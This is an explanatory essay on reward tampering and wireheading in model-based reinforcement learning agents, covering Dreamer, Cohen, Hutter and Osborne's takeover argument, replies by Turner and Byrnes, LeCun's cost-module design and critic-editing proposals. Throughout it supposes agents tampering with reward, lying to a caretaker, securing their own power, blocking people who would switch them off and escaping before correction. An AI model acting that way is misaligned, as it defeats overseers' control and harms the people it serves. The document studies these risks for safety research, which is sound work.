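The proof covers a single action followed by a single reward, and Everitt and Hutter leave open how to choose $C(u)$ reliably. They also assume that the sensor gives false readings only if the agent deliberately causes them. A loose wire would violate this assumption, and the agent could learn the wrong goal without trying to tamper.

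Everitt and colleagues later described related designs in which the agent cannot gain by steering what it learns about its goal. In one, the agent works out what reward function people would have given it if it had followed a harmless fixed policy, and then uses that function. These agents can plan for corrections to their goal instead of resisting them, but they may still have an incentive to get information faster than people would like. In an extreme case, an agent might interrogate its user by force.

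### Ten steps with a sensor and a wire

A simple example shows how a learned reward predictor can first prevent tampering and then encourage it. A delivery robot has ten steps, and rewards count equally whenever they arrive. A sensor gives the robot 1 point for each step it spends delivering parcels. If the robot instead stops work and holds a wire against the sensor, the sensor gives it 10 points per step.

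| Robot | Score for working | Score for holding the wire | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises the predicted sensor reading | 10 | 100 | Tampers |
| Uses a reward predictor trained only on clean data, which scores tampering 0 | 10 | 0 | Works |
| Uses the same predictor after it has learned from tampered readings | 10 | 100 | Tampers |

The world model of the robot with clean data may accurately predict that the wire will produce a reading of 10, just as it predicts what a corridor will look like. But the reward predictor supplies the score, and it assigns no points for holding a wire.

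The score of 0 is an assumption. Holding a wire is unlike anything in the training data, so the predictor could give it almost any score, and any value above 1 per step would make the robot choose the wire. The initial mistake would then be critic exploitation, like TD-MPC2's overrated plans, and would not require earlier tampering.

Suppose a technician tests the sensor with the wire while the robot is recording, or the robot brushes against the wire by accident. The data then contain a reading of 10, which the learning algorithm treats as a correct label. Tampering can become the better plan even if the predictor only partly learns this label. If it gives an 11 per cent chance to a reading of 10 and an 89 per cent chance to 0, its average prediction is 1.1, which is enough. When the robot then holds the wire deliberately, it collects more data that support the same prediction.

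This robot always scored the future with its current reward predictor, and it never planned to change the predictor to get more reward. Current-RF optimization removes the incentive to make such a change, but ordinary training can still cause one.

A robot that could foresee the effect of training might avoid the wire because, by its current standards, touching the wire would turn it into a robot that earns 0 instead of 10. But a robot that protects its predictor in this way would also have a reason to lock out the dispatcher.

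### Dreamer's reward head

In theory, Dreamer comes close to a combination of designs that Everitt and colleagues recommend. It scores imagined futures with its current reward head, which takes the latent state as input instead of the raw image. Everitt and colleagues give a recurrent network's internal state as an example of a belief that a reward function could take as input. Dreamer's imagined rollouts also leave out any future retraining of the reward head, so the actor can't increase its imagined reward by protecting the head from retraining.

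Dreamer 3 keeps this protection only while its reward head is frozen, and only if the head was trained on untampered data. In normal use, the head keeps training on the rewards in the replay buffer. If a tampered reward enters the buffer, the head can learn to predict it. The actor can then practise tampering in many imagined rollouts, even if the agent tampered only once in the real environment. The critic in the 2025 version also trains on recorded rewards, so it can learn the false value directly from them.

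Dreamer 3 could first tamper with its reward by exploring at random. If one of its ten possible actions touches the wire, an agent that spends 1,000 steps within reach has at least a 63 per cent chance of touching it. An engineer can make accidental tampering much less likely by requiring a long sequence of unusual actions, but this is weaker protection against an agent that can plan such a sequence.

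A frozen reward head can start rewarding the wrong behaviour if the world model keeps learning, because the same latent state can come to mean something else. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a model that represents 90 per cent confidence in one state and 10 per cent in another as (0.9, 0.1). A later model could represent the same belief as (0.1, 0.9), and a fixed reward function would then favour the opposite behaviour. To prevent this, the engineer would have to freeze the encoder and the world model too, or keep retraining the head on rewards she has checked.

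Dreamer 4 meets these conditions more closely in its third training phase. The transformer and the reward head no longer change, and the reward labels came from recordings of human players, which the agent cannot alter. This would no longer hold if an operator let the agent collect its own experience and retrained the reward head on the signal the agent received.

Freezing the reward head would also stop Dreamer 3 from learning that a box by the customer's door is not a delivered parcel. The learning algorithm responds the same way to a missing reward at the box and an unexpected reward from the wire, since both differ from the prediction, so it can't distinguish the one that should change the robot's goal from the one that shouldn't.

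An engineer could keep a frozen copy of the reward head and review any situation where its predictions differ greatly from those of the head that is still learning. This would be a crude version of Everitt and Hutter's comparison between the expected reading and the believed value. Dreamer has no equivalent of $C(u)$, so the reviewer would have to judge what people want. The two heads would also need to work with the same latent states, so the engineer would have to keep the encoder and world model fixed or account for their drift.

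### The argument that advanced agents will tamper

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argue in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022) that a capable enough agent will look for a way to tamper with its reward on its own. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen illustrates the problem using the example of a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera films the box, and a program reads the number and gives it to the agent as its reward.

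The agent's experience fits at least two explanations. Reward might depend on the number the box displays or on the number that reaches the camera. The two numbers match throughout ordinary training, but the agent can test the explanations by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. It will then receive a reward of 1, which rules out the explanation people had hoped it would learn. The problem remains even under the favorable assumption that the magic box measures exactly what people want, because the measurement still has to reach the agent through something physical.

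The argument depends on six assumptions:

- The agent is at least as good as a person at coming up with hypotheses about its environment.
- It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the costs and benefits of learning more.
- It does not have a strong built-in bias towards the goal people intended and against the goal of controlling the signal.
- An experiment to distinguish between these goals costs little under either of them.
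- With a rich enough set of actions, the agent can probably achieve an outcome if no theoretical argument could rule it out. This makes some way of controlling the signal likely to exist.
- A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker opponent, such as the people trying to stop it, if winning is possible.

According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, Cohen and his colleagues conclude that an agent that tampers with its reward would outcompete people for resources such as energy, leaving none for growing food. Even after the agent controls its reward, it can use more resources to make losing that control less likely. In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen uses "dangerous AI" for agents that plan over the long term with a learned model of the real world and satisfy all of the paper's assumptions.

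Cohen also discusses ways to build agents that would avoid the problem, such as making them risk-averse. In the ten-step example, suppose the robot does not know whether deliveries or sensor readings count, and scores each plan by the worse of the two possibilities. Working scores 10 either way. Holding the wire scores 100 if readings count and 0 if deliveries count, so the robot scores that plan 0. The robot therefore works, and it has no reason to test the wire, because it could lose a point by spending even one step on the test. It would lose this protection if an accident gave it strong evidence that readings count.

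### The argument that reward need not become the goal

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner disputes the assumption that an agent trained on reward will seek reward. He argues that reward changes an agent during training by making some actions more likely in some situations. An agent rewarded for delivering parcels may come to care about parcels without necessarily caring about the reward signal, particularly if it has never been rewarded for tampering with that signal.

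The disagreement is partly about the agent's motives, not its intelligence. One reply to Cohen's post accepts that an advanced agent could hypothesize that tampering would bring more reward, but holds that the agent need not make that reward its aim. It compares the agent to a monk who knows that narcotics would feel more intense than any meditation and would change his goals, and who declines to take them.

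Turner limits his argument to methods that train a policy directly on reward without a world model. Dreamer's actor learns in a similar way, but from imagined experience, which weakens one part of the argument. Even if the real agent has never received reward for tampering, training in imagination can strengthen the behaviour if the reward head gives imagined tampering a high score. The argument still applies if the head gives it a low score, because training then has no reward with which to strengthen it.

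In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Steven Byrnes argues that an agent with a world model scores its plans by what it has learned to want, which may differ from the reward it correctly expects to receive. So the robot with clean data can foresee a reading of 10 and still prefer to deliver parcels. Byrnes says that whether an agent wireheads depends on what gets the credit when a reward arrives.

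One consideration is the order in which the agent learns things. Suppose a simple reward predictor adds up two features, the number of parcels delivered and the strength of the sensor signal:

$$\hat r = w_1 \times \text{parcels} + w_2 \times \text{signal}$$

During normal work, both features are 1 and so is the reward. If the predictor learns about parcels first, $w_1$ reaches 1 and no error is left to raise $w_2$ above zero, so the predictor gives the wire a score of 0. If it learns about both features together, starting from zero and at the same rate, both weights reach 0.5. Holding the wire makes the signal 10, so the predicted reward is 5 per step, and the robot will choose to tamper even though it has never done so. Both predictors are perfectly accurate on the training data.

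Timing matters too, because if learning mostly credits whatever comes just before an unexpected reward, the reward signal itself may arrive too late to get much credit. Byrnes also mentions that a learning system may be biased towards simple functions of its sensory input. In the robot's case, this bias could favour the sensor signal over the more abstract idea of a delivered parcel.

### Weak and strong drives

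In his essay, Byrnes distinguishes a weak drive to wirehead, which is a desire for more reward, other things being equal, from a strong drive, which makes reward the only thing the agent cares about. He suggests that nearly all people have something like the weak drive but not the strong one, since they want to feel good but also care about other things. He expects a similar result in the agents he describes, because they assign some of the credit for rewards to food, friendship and other concepts.

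A weak drive can still be dangerous. Suppose the robot gets 1 point per step of work, plus a small weight $w$ times the sensor reading, which is 1 while it works and 10 while it holds the wire. Working is then worth $1+w$ per step and holding the wire is worth $10w$, so the robot prefers to work as long as $w$ is below one ninth. With $w = 0.05$, working is worth 1.05 and holding the wire is worth 0.5.

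If the robot could tape the wire in place and keep working, it would get 1.5 points per step, so it would tamper if it lost few points by doing so. It would also stop working if the wire could make the sensor read 1,000, because the reading alone would then be worth 50 points per step. In this example, a cap on the reward predictor's output would keep a weak drive from overwhelming the others. The example assumes that the robot adds up its desires, but a real network might combine them differently.

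The distinction also narrows the dispute. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne describe an agent whose goal has become controlling the reward signal. Byrnes thinks an agent is likely to have a weaker version of that goal but may trade it off against others. They would disagree most about an agent that has learned to value many things and would have to give up one of them to tamper.

### What an experiment would need to show

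The learned reward network that Michaud and colleagues examined in *Seaquest* focused on the score display, the kind of shortcut that Cohen and colleagues worry about. Michaud's *Breakout* network ignored a display that changed too late, which fits Byrnes's point about timing. Neither game let the agent alter the display without scoring points, so the experiments did not test whether an agent would tamper with it.

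Rahtz and colleagues gave their agents a way to tamper with the reward signal through the two red blocks that carried it. R2D2, which learned from that signal, tampered with it, while the agent trained on people's judgements had nothing to gain from tampering and had also been taught to avoid the blocks. The comparison shows that a separate reward predictor need not lead to wireheading when its labels come from outside the signal, but not what would happen if the predictor learned from the signal itself, as Dreamer's does.

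R2D2's behaviour is also compatible with all three views. The agent could discover by trial and error that moving the blocks produced high reward, and training would then make the behaviour more common whether or not the agent had ever represented reward as a goal. An experiment to distinguish the views would have to separate the effect of knowing about tampering from the effect of having been rewarded for it.

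To do this, researchers could train a Dreamer-type agent with the wire out of reach, then add videos of other robots using the wire to the world model's training data. The videos would show the sensor reading rise to 10, but the researchers would leave them out of the reward head's training. The agent could then predict the effect of the wire without having received any reward for using it. Before putting the wire within reach, the researchers would record how the reward head scored imagined tampering. They would also make the agent give up several deliveries to reach the wire.

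If the agent went to the wire even though its reward head gave tampering a low score, that would support the view that a capable agent will investigate the source of its reward. If it kept delivering parcels despite correctly predicting the reading, that would support Turner and Byrnes, at least for that agent. A high score from the reward head would be harder to interpret, because the predictor might have learned to score the signal itself highly or might have made an error in an unfamiliar situation. The researchers could test this by varying the signal and the number of parcels separately in imagined states.

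A negative result from a small agent would not refute Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's argument, because their first assumption requires an agent whose hypotheses are at least as good as a person's. The researchers would need to repeat the test with more capable agents and check whether those agents were more willing to give up deliveries to try the wire. They would also have to stop each trial before the agent received a tampered reward, or reset its networks afterwards, so that the next trial didn't test an agent that had already learned from the wire.

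## LeCun's proposal: a fixed cost module and a trainable critic

A reward predictor that keeps learning can learn the wrong thing from a tampered signal. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, Yann LeCun (2022) proposes an agent whose basic standard of good and bad is a hard-wired cost module that never learns. A separate critic learns to predict the cost. The paper sets out a vision and does not test a finished design. LeCun has since argued that such agents would be safe by design. Steven Byrnes doubts that agents of this kind must end up wireheading, but he argues that nobody knows what to put in the hard-wired module.

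### How the agent would plan

LeCun's agent has a perception module that estimates the current state of the world, a world model that predicts future states, and an actor that proposes sequences of actions. The world model predicts in an abstract latent space and leaves out unpredictable details, such as the movement of every leaf on a tree. LeCun calls this kind of world model a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), and the version with several levels of abstraction H-JEPA. An engineer would have to train a separate decoder to see a predicted future as an image.

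The cost module turns each state into a single number, the energy, which measures the agent's discomfort. Low energy is good, so it works like a reward with the sign reversed:

$$C(s) = \sum_i u_i\, IC_i(s) + \sum_j v_j\, TC_j(s)$$

The functions $IC_i$ make up the intrinsic cost, which engineers fix in advance, and the functions $TC_j$ make up the critic, which learns. Another module, the configurator, sets the weights $u_i$ and $v_j$ so the agent can focus on different subgoals at different times.

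LeCun suggests intrinsic costs for low battery charge, excessive force, extreme heat and handling dangerous tools. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* also lists violations of hard-coded behavioural constraints. LeCun's other terms would make an agent feel good when it stands up (if it is a legged robot), meets new situations, receives praise or sees joy in nearby people.

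To plan, the actor proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts the resulting states, and the cost module adds up their energies. All these modules are differentiable, so the agent can calculate how a small change to each action would alter the total. It adjusts the actions until it finds a sequence with a low total, carries out the first action or the first few, and plans again. This is decision-time planning, as in TD-MPC2.

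LeCun's agent needs no reward predictor because its intrinsic cost is built into the agent and can evaluate predicted states in the same way as real ones. Within the cost module, only the critic has to make estimates, which are of future intrinsic cost.

The critic learns from a memory of past states and their intrinsic costs. In the simplest version, it minimises

$$\big\| IC(s_{\tau+\delta}) - TC(s_\tau) \big\|^2,$$

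which means that it looks at the state at time $\tau$ and predicts the intrinsic cost $\delta$ steps later. More complex versions would predict a discounted sum of later costs.

An engineer who replaced a faulty intrinsic cost should therefore be able to recompute the cost of every stored state and retrain the critic without any new experience. But planning is slow, so LeCun also wants the agent to train a policy to imitate its planned actions and then act without using the world model or the cost. As with Dreamer's frozen actor, behavior learned under the old cost would persist after the repair unless the engineer retrained the policy or made the agent plan instead.

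### The claim of safety by design

In *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) calls for systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". He divides the cost into a task objective, which measures the distance to a goal, and guardrail objectives, which are immutable terms meant to ensure safety. The guardrails apply to every state in the imagined trajectory and, when the agent plans first in outline and then in detail, to every level of the plan.

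The reasoning is that people can steer the agent by choosing these objectives, because it outputs whatever sequence of actions minimises them. LeCun contrasts this with large language models, which he considers uncontrollable. In 2026, as executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, he still describes planning this way. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), an interview, discusses specifying a target state and using optimisation to find the actions that lead there.

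The argument is right about where to look for the goal, at least while the agent is planning, but it gives less assurance about what the agent will do. A guardrail evaluates only the states that the world model predicts, so it cannot penalise a collision with a pedestrian whom the model failed to predict. In his lecture, LeCun mentions planning for the worst of several predicted outcomes, which would help if the collision were among them.

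The configurator is another weak point. In the 2022 design, it sets the weight of each intrinsic cost, and a weight of zero would disable a guardrail without changing its formula. To prevent this, the engineer would have to keep the weight constant as well as the formula.

### Drives that work against control

Byrnes argues in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023) that several of the proposed drives would give the agent reasons to resist people. An agent that dislikes a low battery and expects that people may not recharge it has a reason to secure its own power supply. One that avoids pain has a reason to gain control over anyone who might hurt it, and a curious one has a reason to escape from people who give it nothing interesting to do. Byrnes calls this instrumental convergence, meaning that agents with very different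 goals benefit from power, resources and staying switched on.

Suppose the delivery robot's intrinsic cost is 2 for every hour with a low battery, plus a guardrail cost of 5 for entering a room that someone has put off limits. The robot's battery is low, and the caretaker has put the charging room off limits for the next eight hours. Obeying has a total cost of 16 and disobeying has a cost of 5, so the robot goes in. If the engineer raises the guardrail cost to 20, the robot stays out. It could still persuade the caretaker to open the room by lying about an urgent delivery, because neither term penalises lying.

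Byrnes argues that removing hunger, pain and curiosity from the list would not solve the problem, because the agent may need curiosity to learn at all and useful goals cause it too. An agent whose goal is to design a better solar cell also benefits from having resources and from not being switched off.

Another answer is to treat the agent well, since hungry and curious people can be excellent colleagues. Byrnes says this works with people because most also have innate drives towards kindness and fairness. Someone without those drives may cooperate only while it benefits them.

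The argument applies mainly to agents that can predict what people will do and plan around them. The robot would need a world model that includes the caretaker's reactions, and planners like those described below don't have one. A short planning horizon would protect against this only partly, because the critic can learn that an open charging room leads to lower costs hours later.

### Nobody has written a cost for kindness

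LeCun's list also includes social drives, but Byrnes sees no strong reason to expect them to outweigh the selfish ones, since people have both kinds and sometimes put themselves first. His larger objection is that nobody knows how to write the social drives as code. LeCun describes them in only a few phrases, so Byrnes guesses at how engineers might build them and invites LeCun to correct him.

In this version, the robot records video while moving at random. People then rate the frames from 1 to 10 on five questions: whether the robot is interacting with people, whether people nearby are feeling joy, whether the robot is in company, whether someone is praising it, and whether someone is in pain. Each frame's score is a weighted average of its ratings, with pain lowering the score. The engineers train a network to predict the score, then freeze the network and place it in the intrinsic cost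 module.

Such a network might give an excellent score to a scene in which the robot has strapped people to beds and keeps them on a morphine and heroin drip. The people have company, feel no pain and praise the robot for continuing the drip. Byrnes thinks some failure of this general kind is pretty likely, though he does not claim that the robot would necessarily plan this one.

One commenter proposed a network that first learns how people behave from large amounts of video and then judges how a person would feel in a given situation. Byrnes agrees that learning from unlabelled video first is good practice, but the network would still need labelled examples to connect what it has learned with a score. Learning from video first could reduce its mistakes, but it could still misjudge situations unlike those examples.

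### Two networks that the agent's own search can fool

Byrnes argues that the frozen score network and the critic can both generalise badly, and that the agent worsens the problem by searching for whatever scores well. The score network learned from a limited set of labelled frames but has to score everything the agent sees later. The critic has to evaluate untried plans using what it learned from past costs.

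His example for the score network is an agent that makes films. The agent finds films of happy people pleasing because the network responds to smiling faces on a screen. While adjusting settings in a video editor, it discovers that certain textures produce extraordinarily good scores. It plays the result on a loop, and it has a reason to stop people who want to turn the film off.

Limiting the network's output would not be enough. Suppose a smiling customer is worth 8 points a minute and the robot sees one for five minutes in every hour, which gives 40 points an hour. A film that plays without stopping gives 60 points an hour, even at only 1 point a minute.

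In discussing the critic, Byrnes imagines an agent that can invent new technology and so has an enormous range of possible plans. If the critic wrongly predicts a very low cost for some strange plan, the agent's search is likely to find that plan, and it would look to the agent like a brilliant solution.

Experience can correct the critic but not the score network. As with reward tampering, the film actually lowers the intrinsic cost, so the agent has no error to learn from.

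TD-MPC2 overrated its plans, which supports the part of the argument about critics. Byrnes warns that engineers cannot easily patch such faults even when they can reproduce them, and KataGo supports this warning because its retrained networks lost to new versions of an old attack. But an outside opponent, not KataGo's own search, found the worst of those faults.

A reader of Byrnes's essay objected that LeCun's cost module takes latent states as input, not raw video. The world model might represent a film of a happy person differently from a happy person, and a score network could use that difference. Byrnes accepts that this might reduce the first problem, but argues that people would then have to label latent states they cannot read. If the agent notices someone who is physically comfortable but distressed, the right label may depend on which of the two the latent state emphasises.

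As with Dreamer's frozen reward head, a world model that kept learning could change until it no longer matched the fixed cost module. One commenter suggested slowing the world model's learning so that the model barely changes within each version of the agent, and engineers could update it and the cost module together. This should prevent the mismatch but would limit what the agent could learn between versions.

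An engineer could also penalise plans that are unlike the training data. Byrnes thinks the idea has some promise, but the obvious versions would stop the agent from making new connections or doing research. He says engineers could get round both problems if they could read the trained critic well enough to compare what it favours with what they intended. The intrinsic cost would then not have to be perfect.

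### Leventov's modified architecture

Roman Leventov defends a modified version of the design in *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023). Leventov first questions whether mixed motives are a fault. A robot that obeys completely could be dangerous if the wrong person controlled it, so some conflict between its drives might be useful.

To manage the conflict, he proposes an "Altruism Controller". It would keep statistics on how much social terms contribute to each plan compared with terms such as power and resources. The normal balance depends on the context. Opening a kitchen cabinet to look for a knife needs no social motive, but a plan for a whole day should mostly aim to make people happy by the end of it. If a plan is unusually self-serving, or the situation is entirely new, the controller would make the agent reconsider at a more abstract level or would have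 the configurator adjust the actor.

This could catch the robot that enters the charging room, because that plan's whole advantage comes from the battery term. It would probably be less effective against the film. Suppose social terms normally supply 60 per cent of the benefit of a day's plan. For a day of watching happy faces, they might supply 95 per cent, and the controller would classify the plan as exceptionally altruistic. The check for new situations might flag the first film, but the agent would then plan again with the same faulty score, and the film could again score highest. A check that flagged every new situation would also interrupt useful ideas, much like Byrnes's penalty for unfamiliar plans.

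To address the generalisation problems, Leventov suggests adding components to the critic that judge whether a plan is sound by the standards of human ethics, science, psychology and other disciplines. He admits that this would be hard to do, partly because people disagree about these disciplines. Byrnes replied that he would not know what code to write even if only one person's opinion counted. The new components would presumably also be learned networks, so the agent's search could find their errors too. It might be harder to fool them all at once, but only if they did not share errors.

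Leventov also points out that people have the same weakness, since social media and cults exploit drives that evolved in other conditions. He expects that institutions and incentives will have to contain the problem in machines, as they do in people. He grants that the controller could fail, and that a robot able to alter itself could change even the "immutable" cost. He also thinks the whole approach depends on an enormous amount of new science. His reply gives engineers something to try against the conflict between drives, but it leaves Byrnes's two generalisation problems largely unresolved.

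### Planning towards a picture

Researchers have built planners that use parts of LeCun's design, with much simpler costs. In DINO-WM, a frozen image encoder turns camera images into latent states, and a world model learns to predict how actions change them. The user supplies a picture of the desired outcome. The planner then looks for $H$ actions that minimise

$$\big\| \hat z_{H+1} - z_{\text{goal}} \big\|^2,$$

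the squared distance between the predicted final state and the encoded picture. There is no critic and no guardrail.

In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025), Parthasarathy, Kalra and colleagues, including LeCun, investigated why using the gradient of the cost to improve a plan, as LeCun proposes, worked less well in world models than sampling many plans. They suggested that optimised action sequences might drive the world model into states unlike its training data, where its errors build up. The cost might also change so unevenly from one plan to the next that the planner gets stuck on a poor one.

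They tried a remedy for each. In Online World Modeling, the planner produces a plan, a simulator shows where it really leads, and the world model trains on the result. Adversarial World Modeling needs no simulator. It makes small changes to recorded states and actions, chosen to cause the largest prediction error, and trains the model on the altered examples:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta_z,\,\delta_a} \big\| f_\theta(z_t+\delta_z,\; a_t+\delta_a) - z_{t+1} \big\|^2\Big]$$

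Here $f_\theta$ is the world model, and $\delta_z$ and $\delta_a$ are the changes, each within a fixed limit. The table gives percentage success rates from the revised version of the paper for three tasks in which the agent pushes an object or finds its way past walls. CEM is a sampling planner like the one in TD-MPC2.

| Planner and world model | PushT | PointMaze | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, original model | 76 | 68 | 80 |
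| Gradient, online training | 76 | 88 | 80 |
| Gradient, adversarial training | 92 | 98 | 96 |
| CEM, original model | 92 | 92 | 82 |

On a fourth task, reaching with a robot arm, adversarial training raised the success rate by 34 points to 76 per cent, compared with 66 per cent for CEM. Planning with gradients took less than a tenth of CEM's time.

Online training did not help on two of the three tasks and did not reduce the gap between the model's predictions and the simulator's results. Parthasarathy and colleagues conclude that a lack of data about the states reached in planning may not be the main cause. Adversarial training reduced the gap and made the cost change more smoothly from one plan to the next.

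This result concerns the world model, a third place where generalisation can fail, besides the score network and the critic. It also shows the limits of adversarial training as an answer to Byrnes. The altered examples stay close to recorded ones, and changes that are too large make planning worse. The training target remains the recorded next state, even though a changed action might lead to a different one. The method therefore makes the model less sensitive to small changes but gives it no information about unfamiliar plans.

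### A critic trained on a frozen world model

A distance between latent states can be a poor cost even if the world model is perfect. Suppose one goal lies 1 unit away along one latent axis and another lies 2 units away along a second axis. Multiplying every value on the first axis by 10 and adjusting the world model to the new units leaves its predictions just as accurate, but the first goal is now 10 units away and appears further than the second. Sommer and Schilling (2026) prove a general version of this point in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* and train a critic instead.

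Their critic learns from recorded trajectories to estimate how many steps remain between a latent state and a goal. They also train a planner, RP1, which takes a plan, the critic's estimate for its final state and the gradient, and outputs a better plan. The world model stays frozen while both learn. The next table compares success rates in per cent. In TwoRoom the agent has to go through a doorway, in Reacher it moves a two-link arm, and in Cube a robot arm moves a cube. LeWorldModel and PLDM are published world-model designs.

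| Task | World model | CEM, latent distance | CEM, critic | RP1, critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom, goal 100 steps away | LeWorldModel | 13 | 73 | 99 |
| TwoRoom, goal 100 steps away | PLDM | 52 | 49 | 94 |
| Reacher, strict tolerance | LeWorldModel | 80 | 63 | 95 |
| Reacher, strict tolerance | PLDM | 80 | 56 | 87 |
| Cube, goal 25 steps away | LeWorldModel | 74 | 80 | 93 |
| Cube, goal 25 steps away | PLDM | 63 | 75 | 85 |

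In TwoRoom, latent distance can make a point just behind the wall look close, and the critic largely solved this when used with LeWorldModel. In Reacher, the critic made CEM worse, although RP1 did very well with the same critic. CEM evaluates 9,000 imagined plans per decision and RP1 only nine, so CEM may have found more states that the critic wrongly rated as close to the goal. The evidence is mixed, because MPPI also evaluates 9,000 plans and did about as well in Reacher with the critic as with latent distance. Comparing the predicted number of steps with the real number would help settle this.

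RP1 did exploit its world model. Sommer and Schilling examined its failures in the cube task and found that LeWorldModel predicted that the cube would attach to the arm even when the gripper had missed it. They collected real attempts by the trained planner, retrained the world model on them and then retrained the planner. Success rose from 92.7 to 95.0 per cent with LeWorldModel and from 85.3 to 93.3 per cent with PLDM. The false grasps became much rarer but did not disappear, and it is unclear when they would recur. Parthasarathy and colleagues tried a similar idea, online training, which mostly failed, so whether retraining helps seems to depend on the task and the planner.

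Users can change the goal in these systems just by supplying another picture, though RP1 needs retraining if the world model or the distance to the goal changes. But no single picture specifies that a customer should be treated fairly. Both studies use costs based on reaching a physical goal and leave out hunger, curiosity, kindness and guardrails, so they test LeCun's planning method but not his claim about safety.

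### Refining the cost along the way

Another reply to Byrnes is that safety is an engineering problem, which people will work out as they refine the rest of the design. Every module in LeCun's paper is a sketch, so demanding a finished cost function may seem unfair. Byrnes anticipates this reply and compares the project to creating a new intelligent species. He argues that people should settle whether that species would care about them before continuing, rather than treat the question as one detail among many.

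One reason he gives is that nobody knows whether the problem has a solution. The existence of kind people is decent evidence that it does, but kindness may depend on growing up with a human body in a human community. Another is that the solution could take a long time to find. If researchers finish the other modules first, they could publish how to build capable, selfish agents before anyone knows how to build kind ones.

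The experiments with latent planners partly support the engineering view, since they suggest that refinement works for faults that people notice in time and can label correctly. Researchers found a specific fault, the imaginary grasp, and made it rarer in one or two rounds of retraining. But a missed cube is harmless and easy to see, and a simulator supplies the correct outcome. A wrong score for kindness would be harder to label because no simulator supplies the right one, and an agent watching its own film would be harder to notice because it would record a very low cost.

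Engineers could try a harmless version of the film example now. They could train a score network on simulated people, freeze it as the intrinsic cost, and give the agent control of a screen in the simulated room. If the planner ignored the people and used the screen, the engineers could retrain the network on the images it displayed and let the planner search again. The number of rounds before the planner stopped finding new images would be a first measure of how well refinement works for a social cost.

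## Proposals to edit the critic of a brain-like agent

Nobody knows how to write a cost function for kindness, but an agent that has watched and read enough human material will probably have learned a concept of kindness, because it needs one to predict what people do. Seth Herd and Steven Byrnes have each proposed editing the agent's critic so that it assigns a high value to such a concept. Both proposals are for a brain-like agent, one that learns much as a human brain does over a lifetime. Nobody has built such an agent, so the case for editing rests on arguments, animal experiments and comparisons with simpler agents.

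### Raising the value of one concept

In *Human preferences as RL critic values* (2023), Herd suggests that human preferences come largely from a critic in the brain. If someone values freedom, her concept of freedom triggers a release of dopamine, a chemical that signals that prospects are better than the brain had predicted. The evidence is good for simple predictions in animals. When a red light always comes on three seconds before a hungry mouse gets food, the mouse's dopamine system learns to respond to the light. The response is about half as large if food follows only half the time. Herd acknowledges that there is no direct data on abstract ideas.

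If a critic like this governed an artificial agent, engineers could prompt the agent to think about human flourishing, or whatever goal they chose. They would then press a "set value to max" button, which would strengthen the connections from the active concepts to the critic.

Byrnes describes much the same edit in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI* (2023). He asks the reader to imagine the person they most admire announcing that the moon is wonderful. Someone who took this to heart might collect moon-themed cards, volunteer for a lunar mission and oppose anyone who wanted to blow up the moon. One change in value would affect many plans, because the brain scores a thought by combining the values of the concepts in it. As a simple model, Byrnes suggests a linear critic:

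$$V = \sum_i w_i\,a_i$$

Here $a_i$ is how strongly the thought activates concept $i$, and $w_i$ is that concept's value. Suppose the delivery robot's critic gives "helping a customer" a value of 1 and "effort" a value of −2. The engineer then raises the value of "helping a customer" from 1 to 10.

| Plan | Helping | Effort | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry the parcel upstairs | 1.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 8.0 |
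| Leave it in the lobby | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 2.6 |

The robot now climbs the stairs, although nobody has rewarded it for doing so or changed what it knows about stairs.

The simple sum would wrongly give a positive score to the thought of a villain blowing up the moon, because that thought also contains the moon. Byrnes suggests that the brain treats this as two thoughts in a row, one with the moon and one without it, and responds to the drop in value between them. He is unsure of the details.

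Later that year, Herd endorsed Byrnes's plan in *We have promising alignment plans with low taxes*, calling it one of two that stood out for being specific and practical. Byrnes himself has no strong reason to believe the plan would work, or that it wouldn't, and offers it as the least bad one he knows.

### What the edit needs

The edit can succeed only if four conditions hold, and both authors leave some of them open.

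| Condition | Herd | Byrnes |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has a usable concept | Evoke it with a prompt; decoding concepts is unsolved | Find it while the agent watches videos, then check it |
| The critic takes the concept as input | The critic shares the agent's learned representations | The critic adds up the values of concepts |
| Behaviour follows the critic | Directly when the agent plans, and through training when it acts from habit | The agent keeps thoughts that score well and drops the others |
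| The new value lasts | He worries that it may shift | He hopes for the best |

To find the concept, engineers could record which artificial neurons become active when someone in a video says "human flourishing". But those neurons might represent a person saying the words, or even a person saying them in a video, rather than the concept itself. Byrnes would therefore study when else the neurons are active and what they connect to. He also thinks the agent may need some training in a robot body so that it can tell the real world from videos.

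The edit also has to happen after the agent understands the concept but before it can hide its thoughts or copy itself elsewhere. Byrnes hopes there is a gap between these two stages and suggests keeping the agent isolated until the edit is done.

An agent that valued only human flourishing might also neglect its battery. In principle it could reason each time that charging will eventually help people, but Byrnes thinks a real agent needs to value useful steps directly. He proposes letting the old values fade while the learning algorithm assigns new values to whatever serves flourishing. The agent would then value some of these steps for their own sake, and nothing in its code would distinguish them from the final goal. Byrnes hopes that flourishing would keep the highest value, since a step gets less value than the goal it serves.

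Herd himself points out that an agent that values an abstract idea, such as freedom, could satisfy itself by daydreaming about it. He answers that a critic can learn exceptions. If food follows a red light but never follows a red and a blue light together, an animal learns to expect no food when it sees both. In the same way, a critic could learn that merely imagining freedom brings no reward. One commenter did not see how this would solve the problem and thought such a critic would be too easy to short-circuit. Herd replied that someone who spends the afternoon daydreaming about food will be very hungry by evening, and that the critic can learn from the mistake.

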